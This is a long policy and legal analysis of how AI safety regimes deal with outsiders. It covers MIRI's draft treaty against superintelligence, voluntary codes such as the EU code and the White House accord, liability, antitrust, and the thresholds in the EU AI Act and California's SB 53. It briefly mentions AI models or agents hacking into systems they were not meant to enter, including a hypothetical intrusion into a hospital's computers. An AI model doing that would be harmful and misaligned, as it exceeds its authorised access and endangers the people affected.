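The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter regime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join later. The draft gives non-parties far more attention than most treaties do, because a superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone.

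Under Article I, each party must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" that other parties take to prevent such development in non-party states. Because of the "or", a party could refuse to take part in sanctions against Sudland, but it couldn't help Sudland evade them. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, confirms that parties themselves would have no duty to enforce the ban on outsiders. Article X similarly encourages, but does not require, parties to help detect dangerous projects in non-party countries.

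The draft's export rules are stricter. Sales of AI chips would normally be approved between parties and refused to non-parties. Even other advanced chips, including those in ordinary phones, could go to non-parties only with authorisation and tracking. Parties also could not assist banned research abroad. An outsider would therefore lose access to the most powerful AI hardware, and its electronics industry would depend on permits from a body that the United States and China controlled.

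Article XII covers what happens if these limits fail. It allows a party to take "Protective Actions", which can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, if there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and they should normally follow measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The party must publicly explain its purpose, stop once the danger has passed, and not use the actions to take territory or change a government.

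MIRI would prefer outsiders to join, and in a post answering critics its Technical Governance Team proposes offering them supervised access to the members' computing clusters, technical assistance and help with costs. The United States and China would pay for most of the early monitoring, so that joining later would be cheaper for small countries. Outsiders that still refused would face bans on their AI services as well as the loss of chips. MIRI expects the agreement to grow in stages, starting with joint promises and information sharing between the two leading powers, and turning to the remaining holdouts only once there is a binding agreement.

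The draft also considers Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but may be unable to join because many states, including China, do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Any AI treaty will need a category like this for outsiders that are willing to follow the rules.

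### Escalation, legality and outsiders with their own chips

A strike on another country's data centre could start a war, especially if that country had nuclear weapons. MIRI argues that governments would consider force anyway once they understood the danger, and that inspections, talks and a known sequence of milder measures would make its use less likely. This is plausible for disputes between parties, who would have agreed to the procedure. However, the draft lets a state skip the milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a secret project close to success would almost always look like such a situation.

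The legal basis for force is also weak. Parties would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but under the consent rule that promise would not bind non-parties. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training a model is very unlike the usual examples. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. MIRI also cites Chapter VII of the Charter as precedent for lawful military action, but that chapter gives the power to the Security Council, not to individual states.

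The draft would have its Executive Council review each action afterwards. At first, the Council would consist only of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. An outsider would have good reason to doubt that the review would protect it. An independent panel would be more credible, but the two powers might reject one.

An outsider may already have the chips it needs. Export controls can't take them back, and the outsider might use them before anyone could stop it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips would have to join the agreement. It expects other countries' chips to wear out and become obsolete. Replacing them would be extremely hard, because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea dominate the essential steps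 in making advanced chips.

This reply works only if the coalition includes the countries that matter. China is building its own chip industry, so a coalition that excluded it could slow it but perhaps not stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they think developers elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses from late 2025, but they explain why the draft does not leave outsiders alone.

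Better training methods could also make old chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run that needed 27,000 chips would need 1,000 three years later to finish in the same time. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Outsiders could continue the research, though probably more slowly, since the past rate of progress came from a worldwide industry with abundant computing power. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects a state with few chips to need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

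Such a state might hire researchers from member countries. Under the draft, the ban on assisting prohibited research would still apply to people who go abroad, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team wants those who break it to risk arrest. It also proposes paid positions in safer research, which would make defectors more expensive to recruit. The second measure seems easier to justify, because restricting where scientists may travel seriously interferes with their freedom and might discourage them from reporting what they know.

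MIRI's team uses North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat countries that defy the rules. Sanctions made North Korea poorer but did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. A note to Article I of the nearly identical treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It*, lists India, Pakistan and Israel as other states that acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppliers later relaxed their restrictions on civil nuclear trade with India. The note treats a single superintelligence built by an outsider as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war, so an AI regime that was only as successful as the nuclear one would have failed. MIRI's plan therefore needs much better enforcement than its precedents achieved, and the best reason it offers for thinking this is possible is the small number of chip suppliers.

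### How much of the market members must control

Most outsiders will be weighing the burden of the rules against what they would lose by being excluded, not trying to build superintelligence in secret. Drafters can estimate whether a market ban is large enough to change these outsiders' decisions.

In this invented case, Sudland's leading developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and keeps 40 per cent of it, or $4 billion, as profit. It gains $1.2 billion a year by staying outside a safety regime, because it avoids testing costs and releases its models sooner. The regime's members threaten to ban its products, but the developer thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that they will enforce the ban.

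The expected loss from staying out is the chance of enforcement, times the members' share of the developer's market, times its total profit. The break-even share is therefore:

$1.2 billion ÷ (0.6 × $4 billion) = 0.5, or 50 per cent

| Members' share of the developer's market | Expected yearly loss from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 × 0.25 × $4 billion = $0.6 billion | Stay out, and come out $0.6 billion ahead |
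| 50% | 0.6 × 0.50 × $4 billion = $1.2 billion | No difference |
| 70% | 0.6 × 0.70 × $4 billion = $1.68 billion | Join, and avoid a net loss of $0.48 billion |

Credible enforcement can substitute for a larger membership. If the developer thought a ban 90 per cent likely, members would need to make up only a third of its market, compared with all of it if the likelihood were 30 per cent. Automatic restrictions like those in the certification proposal could therefore do more than adding several members. Benefits for members also reduce the share needed. If joining brought access to shared computing worth $0.3 billion a year, the net gain from staying out would fall to $0.9 billion and the break-even share to 37.5 per cent.

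The calculation assumes that the developer loses the average profit on each banned sale and can't find other customers. If it could replace half of the lost profit elsewhere, members would have to make up its whole market before joining was more profitable than staying out. But a ban could reduce its profit by more than the calculation assumes, because much of its spending on research and data centres would continue after the sales stopped.

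With these figures, the largest possible expected loss is $2.4 billion a year, and only if members control the entire market. If the developer or its government expected to gain more than that by staying out, no market ban at this level of enforcement would bring it in. The members would then have to deny it chips, offer it something it valued more, or plan for a regime without it.

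## When a company does not sign a voluntary code

Trade bans and chip controls put pressure on states that stay outside a treaty. A company that declines to sign a voluntary code faces nothing as severe and has usually broken no rule. The consequences of refusing depend mainly on whether the code is backed by law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is based on the AI Act, so a company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. The White House accord of September 2026 has no statutory basis, and a company that refuses it has no obligations under it.

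### What signing the EU code gives

Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers whose models present systemic risk. The Act states each duty in general terms, and the code adds specific steps:

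| Duty under the AI Act | What a signatory of the code promises |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Fill in a standard form for each model and keep it up to date |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Not bypass paywalls when collecting data, obey websites' machine-readable refusals, and handle complaints |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a safety framework, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model |
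| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. A developer that does not follow the code or a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties, but a non-signatory has to design its own measures and persuade the Commission that they are good enough.

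Suppose a non-signatory takes 20 days to report that its model helped a criminal injure someone. A signatory that took this long would have missed the code's deadline. The non-signatory can argue that 20 days was not an undue delay, and it might be right, but it will not know until the Commission or a court decides.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. It expects a non-signatory to describe its own measures, for example in a "gap analysis" that compares them with those in the code. A non-signatory may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it fines a developer.

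Signing the code offers less protection than following a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity. Under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. That promise had little financial value, because the Commission could not fine any developer of general-purpose models before 2 August 2026.

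### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. In support, he cited a recent letter from more than 40 large European businesses asking the Commission to delay the Act.

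His complaint about scope has some basis. For example, the code normally expects outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk, whereas the Act requires testing but doesn't expressly require outsiders to do it. The code is optional, so a company that finds it excessive can comply with the Act alone, as Meta chose to do. But if the Commission judges Meta's measures by how far they depart from the code, the code is in practice also the standard for companies that rejected it. How far this happens will depend on whether the AI Office accepts measures that are quite different from the code's but work equally well.

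Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In its announcement, it supported that chapter but called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature and noted that xAI would have to show by other means that it complied with the transparency and copyright duties. If companies had been required to sign the whole code or none of it, xAI might well have refused the safety chapter too. Drafters who care most about safety therefore have a reason to put safety commitments in a chapter that companies can sign separately.

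It is not yet clear whether the Commission has treated non-signatories differently since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation into a large AI model, and the AI Office could send Meta extra questions without announcing it. Developers have until August 2027 to make their older models comply. For now, the main evidence that refusing to sign puts a company at a disadvantage is the Commission's own statement of what it may do. A better test would be to compare how many requests Meta and a signatory of similar size receive for each model, though the result could mislead if Meta's models differed in risk or if Meta answered less fully.

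### The White House accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg, whose company had refused to sign the EU's code, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, according to press reports that Stan (2026) summarises in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*.

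The accord fills a single page, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes. Each signatory promises four layers of control. The original text set no timetable, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which CNA reports in the White House's words:

| Layer | What the company promises | Date agreed in December |
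|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
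| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, but a company can hire an auditor on time and still give it little to examine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method. Two signatories could therefore pass audits of very different quality, and a customer would have trouble telling the difference.

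The accord has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times reports that it is not legally enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". A signatory without an auditor on 1 January 2027 will face embarrassment and perhaps a call from the White House.

Companies face no penalty for staying out. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed all three chapters of the EU code, so not signing the accord does not show that they oppose safety commitments in general.

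Microsoft and Amazon may lose some influence by not signing. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text allows that its steps may later become law. If Congress started from the signatories' standards, companies that had not signed would have to follow rules their competitors had written. Microsoft and Amazon are both well able to lobby Congress themselves, so a smaller company that did not sign would lose more.

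### How a signature can create liability

Nobody can enforce the accord itself, but a regulator might be able to punish a company for misleading people about following it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to show that any law required the company to make the claim.

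The FTC has used this power before to enforce a voluntary code. Under the Safe Harbor scheme of 2000, American companies could promise to follow European privacy principles in order to receive personal data from Europe. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of breaking those principles when it launched a social network called Buzz. Google settled and accepted outside privacy audits for 20 years. A company that had never joined Safe Harbor could not have faced that charge.

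The same reasoning could apply to the White House accord. Suppose two developers neglect to hire an outside auditor and their models cause harm, but only one had signed the accord and told customers that it complied. A regulator can accuse that developer of deception. The other made no such promise, so it faces less legal risk for the same conduct.

Several things reduce this risk:

- Courts often treat vague promises as aspirations. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders with an ethics code that its chief executive broke. "Robust" internal controls could be similarly hard to pin down, though hiring an auditor by a stated day is not.
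- The December dates come from a White House statement. A regulator would have to connect them to something the company told its own customers.
- The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and fines follow if the company breaks the order.
- A federal agency may be reluctant to sue over an accord that the president sponsors. State attorneys general are more likely to try, as their lawsuits against OpenAI over its safety claims suggest.

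Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it claims to follow, if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the breach would affect the average consumer's decisions. The directive also forbids traders from falsely claiming to have signed a code. A consumer authority could perhaps use these rules against a developer that advertised that it had signed the AI code, although no court has settled whether they apply.

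A developer that refuses to sign a voluntary code probably still makes public statements about safety, and it can face legal claims over them. California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers, whether or not they sign, to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

Company lawyers can reasonably advise against signing a promise that adds legal risk and offers no benefit. The companies that sign anyway may be those that already comply or those that expect nobody to check. A drafter who wants careful companies to sign specific promises should offer them something in return, as the EU does by letting companies use its code to demonstrate compliance.

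### The Seoul commitments and California's SB 813

The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 offered companies little beyond a good reputation. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

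Several signatories missed the deadline without any formal consequence. xAI had only a draft safety policy ready for the Paris summit and adopted a final version that August. Still, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in 2025. Later that year, California's SB 53 made publication compulsory for the largest developers. It is hard to say how much the Seoul summit contributed, because some of these companies already had policies and California had its own reasons to legislate. But the summit did at least mean that legislators could require something many developers had already agreed to do.

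Another California bill, SB 813, instead rewards companies that take part. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been optional, but a certified developer could have used it as a defence if sued over injury or property damage caused by the certified model. An uncertified developer would have faced the ordinary law of negligence.

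A reward of this kind could attract many more companies than the White House accord, because certification would reduce a developer's legal risk. But people harmed by a certified model might lose claims they would otherwise have won, and developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators could limit both problems by treating the certificate as evidence of reasonable care that a victim can rebut, and by withdrawing approval from certifiers whose clients have too many accidents.

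### Whether to make the rules compulsory

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the White House accord but does not think it is enough. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, sets out principles for a federal law on the most advanced AI. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his central argument, that a single company backing away from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. He therefore wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

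The earlier example of ten developers supports his point, because one careless developer accounted for nearly all the danger and a voluntary code would let that developer refuse to sign.

Amodei's proposed law would require:

- risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release;
- tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with power for regulators to block dangerous models;
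- outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successors; and
- limits on training or deploying models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it plans to test its own waiting period. InfoCom reports that this period will be 14 days, far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. According to Diario TI, he describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Part of the difference is probably because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. A law that made every American developer wait would remove much of that disadvantage.

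Voluntary safety practices can still spread between companies. Amodei describes asking new Anthropic recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of its safety practices had attracted them. He claims those companies then became much more interested in the practices. He is describing his own company, but the effect is plausible where skilled staff are scarce. It would be weaker for a developer whose staff and customers don't care about safety.

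David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied on the same day. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection to a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. He argued that it would catch smaller developers, for whom the fixed costs of compliance are much harder to bear. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes a post in which he accused Anthropic's lobbyists of seeking a rule that would burden its competitors. He also wrote that a start-up that adapted an openly available model of that size would "presumably" inherit every duty.

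Sacks is right about how fixed costs work. Suppose compliance costs any covered developer $30 million a year, an invented figure:

| Developer's yearly AI revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.15% |
| $600 million | 5% |
| $50 million | 60% |

Whether the smallest developer has to pay depends on how legislators write the threshold. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover a developer only if it passed 10²⁵ operations and also either had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The developer in the table with $50 million in revenue would therefore be exempt unless its research spending exceeded $1 billion a year. Sacks was describing what he said Anthropic's lobbyists were seeking in Congress, which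 might differ from the published framework. His objection would be much stronger against a bill with only the operations threshold. Even with the revenue test, the developer with $600 million in revenue would carry a burden that, as a share of revenue, is more than 30 times the largest developer's.

Other critics doubt that compulsory rules would restrain the large laboratories much. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but expects that a company could technically comply without changing what it does. He also writes that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised them. A voluntary code has the same enforcement problems, but under a law a regulator could demand more. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar thinks Amodei's plan is too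 mild and wants to ban AI that is too powerful to control.

A self-regulatory organisation would be a compromise. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would write much of the detail, as it does under the White House accord. But the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to the Authority, which can fine or expel them. An AI version would need a similar law to cover developers that preferred not to join.

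Legislation may be easier to pass once the new Congress meets in January 2027, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coolly. A federal law would also have little effect on foreign developers that do no business in the United States. To address this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China.

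### Antitrust limits on joint pressure

Without a law, signatories might try to punish companies that refuse to sign themselves. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, sells chips to most of the world's AI developers. If the six signatories agreed that Nvidia would stop supplying any developer that refused to sign, that would be a far stronger incentive than anything in the accord, but it would probably expose all six to an antitrust lawsuit.

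American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint refusal to deal with a competitor. The Supreme Court considered a similar refusal in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* in 1961. An association of gas companies and equipment makers tested gas burners for safety and other qualities, and its members refused to supply gas for burners it had not approved. A manufacturer claimed that the tests were unfair and that approved competitors had influenced them. The Court allowed the manufacturer's lawsuit to proceed.

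A good motive does not necessarily make such an agreement legal. In the 1970s, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it was up to Congress to decide whether competition itself is too dangerous. A court could reject a similar defence of an agreement among AI laboratories to train more slowly. Informal support from the White House would not be enough either. Oil companies that had jointly raised petrol prices in the 1930s pointed to encouragement from federal officials, but in 1940 the Court held that only Congress could have given them immunity.

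These precedents are relevant to the call for the industry to slow down together, which Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) trace to Amodei's first essay, published in September. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown combining voluntary cooperation with regulation would be a cartel that protects Anthropic and other large companies. A private agreement to limit output is closer to a cartel than a public law is, although a law can also protect established companies if they have too much say in writing it. In the passage the magazine quotes, Amodei prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

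Companies can do a good deal without breaking antitrust law. Each can decide on its own to delay a model or refuse a risky customer, though a dominant supplier has less freedom to refuse. They can usually share safety research, and set technical standards through an open process that doesn't unfairly exclude rivals. They can also lobby together for a law that binds everyone, which US antitrust law generally protects. If they want to coordinate the pace of training, they should ask Congress for a narrow exemption that names the permitted agreements and puts a regulator in charge of them. Otherwise, a developer that refuses to sign could sue the signatories.

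## Working through the case of a developer that never joins

A developer that has signed no code, and whose country has joined no AI treaty, can still have many legal duties. They come from governments with power over its staff, customers or suppliers, and none of these governments needs the developer's consent. Six questions will identify most of the duties:

1. Where is the developer established?
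2. Is its home state a party to an AI treaty?
3. Where do people buy or use its models?
4. Where do its chips, data centres and money come from?
5. Is it large enough for the rules to cover it?
6. Does it release the model at all?

The home state comes first because it has the most power over the developer. Its police can enter the laboratory, and its courts can freeze the developer's bank accounts. The last two questions can rule out laws that would otherwise apply, since a law may exempt developers that are small or that don't release their models.

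### The home state and its treaties

Large developers often have companies, laboratories or data centres in several countries. The answer to the first question should list all of these countries, because each government can search or seize what is on its territory. A home state can also regulate what its companies do abroad, as the United States does with bribery. Norland could require its laboratory to get a licence even for a model trained on rented computers in Sudland.

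In December 2026 the second question has the same answer for every developer, because the Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. Once a treaty is in force, the answer depends on whether the developer's home state has ratified it, whether that state used an opt-out, and how its national law implements the treaty. If the home state is not a party, its ordinary law still applies. A laboratory whose AI agents break into a hospital's computers may be liable under hacking or negligence law, although those laws mostly apply after the harm is done.

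### Selling into the European Union

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Act also covers AI systems run from abroad if people in the Union use the output. A Sudland firm that used AI to screen job applicants for a German employer would come under the Act even if all its staff and servers were in Sudland.

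The developer can place its model on the market without selling it separately. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this normally happens when a developer builds the model into its own product and offers that product to others.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models need no representative unless the model presents systemic risk.

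The Commission's powers come from four articles, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. It can:

- demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance;
- evaluate the model, if necessary with outside experts and access to the source code;
- request that the developer comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model; and
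- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer for refusing one of these requests, even if the model itself complies with the Act. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million, below which the €15 million ceiling takes over:

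| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million, or 37.5% of turnover |

Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission is unlikely to take more than a third of a small company's turnover. It may also have trouble collecting anything from a developer with no European assets, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties.

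Experience with data protection suggests this is a real weakness. Friedl (2025) notes that the AI Act's rule on representatives follows the pattern of the EU's data-protection law and several other statutes. In 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses, €525,000 for failing to appoint a representative. Between 2022 and 2024 the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no EU office, a total of more than €90 million. Clearview disputed their jurisdiction and has apparently paid little or none of the fines.

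A developer that wants European customers is in a weaker position than Clearview. Those customers have assets in Europe, and national authorities can act against products that break the Act, so a business would take a risk by building on a model whose developer was defying the Commission.

### Licences that exclude Europeans

Some developers have tried to avoid the European market by refusing to license their models there. Meta's terms for the Llama 4 models, published in April 2025, withhold rights from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. Europeans may still use products that others have built on the models. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, wrote a broader exclusion for HunyuanVideo, a video-generating model published in December 2024. That licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids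 using the model or its output there. Both companies have changed their terms between releases, so a lawyer has to read each model's licence.

The developer has not given European users permission to use the model and could sue them, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

Under the AI Act, the exclusion can change who counts as the model's provider and so who has the provider's duties. Suppose a developer supplies its model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a system and sells the system in Europe. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines normally still treat the developer as the model's provider, but if the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company that sells the system becomes the provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the exclusion has to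 cover systems intended for the EU market.

Tencent's wording seems to meet this condition. Meta's fits less well because it expressly allows Europeans to use other companies' products based on the model. Neither wording would help a developer that offered the same model in Europe through its own chatbot, because the developer would itself have placed the model on the market there.

If the exclusion works, the provider's duties pass to a company that may be unable to perform them. A business that downloaded the weights can't easily summarise training data it has never seen. A careful European firm will probably choose another model, which may be what the developer wanted. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice might disagree, especially if a developer excluded Europeans on paper and knowingly let them download the model.

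A licence that excludes the whole EU also almost certainly disqualifies the model from the Act's partial exemption for open-source models, which requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. If a court decided that the developer had placed the model on the EU market after all, the developer could not rely on the exemption.

The licence can work much like an opt-out that any developer may claim without asking. But regulators get no tests, incident reports or anything else in return. The licence also doesn't make the model safer, because it won't deter a criminal who downloads the model.

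### Chips, data centres and money

A developer with no foreign customers may still need foreign suppliers, whose governments can attach conditions to the sale. The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has several times changed which chips it allows. These controls still apply after a chip has been exported, so a company in another country that resells one without permission can break US law.

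American investment rules that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from certain deals with Chinese developers, including some that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules bind the investor, so a Chinese developer does not violate them by seeking American money, but it may not get any.

A data centre is subject to the law of the country where it stands. If a Sudland developer rents computers in Norland, Norland can require their owner to identify the customer and refuse an unlicensed training run. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has proposed an agreement that would build on this power. Members would gather their AI chips into monitored clusters and check how customers used them, partly to stop outsiders from training models by remote access. No treaty contains such rules yet, so the answer to the fourth question depends on the laws of each supplying country.

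### Size thresholds in Europe and the American states

A developer should compare its largest model and its revenue with the threshold in each law. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. California's law starts much higher, according to the text in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025):

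| Category | Training operations | Yearly revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | More than 10²³ | No test | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | No test | The above, plus risk assessment, security and incident reports |
| California: frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | No test | A report with each new model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
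| California: large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | The above, plus a published safety framework and summaries of the risks from internal use |

DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's threshold for training compute is the same as the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also use revenue of more than $500 million to identify the largest developers.

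California counts the operations a developer uses to refine a model as well as those in the original training run. If the first run takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations and later training adds 4 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the state's threshold of 10²⁶. But the developer must have used that much computing power itself. A start-up that makes small changes to another company's large model is therefore not a frontier developer, so California's law does not cause the problem that Sacks feared from a federal threshold.

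The revenue test counts everything the corporate group earned in the previous calendar year, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be classed as a large developer. It is odd that a law about catastrophic risk would not also class a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue as one.

California's penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no specific penalty for ignoring them. The state could perhaps use its general law on unfair business practices against them.

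SB 53 does not specify where a developer must be for the law to apply. It clearly covers a company that trains its models in California, and it probably covers one that sells them there. In 2023 the US Supreme Court refused to strike down a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farms were in other states. A court would be much less willing to apply California's law to a developer with no business in the state. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, avoided this doubt by covering models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

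Any of these state laws could change soon. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, and from January 2027 a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds.

### Models that stay inside the company

Keeping a model private removes fewer duties in California than in Europe. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it starts training a large enough model. Whether or not outsiders can use the model, the company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. Only the report that accompanies each new model depends on release to outsiders.

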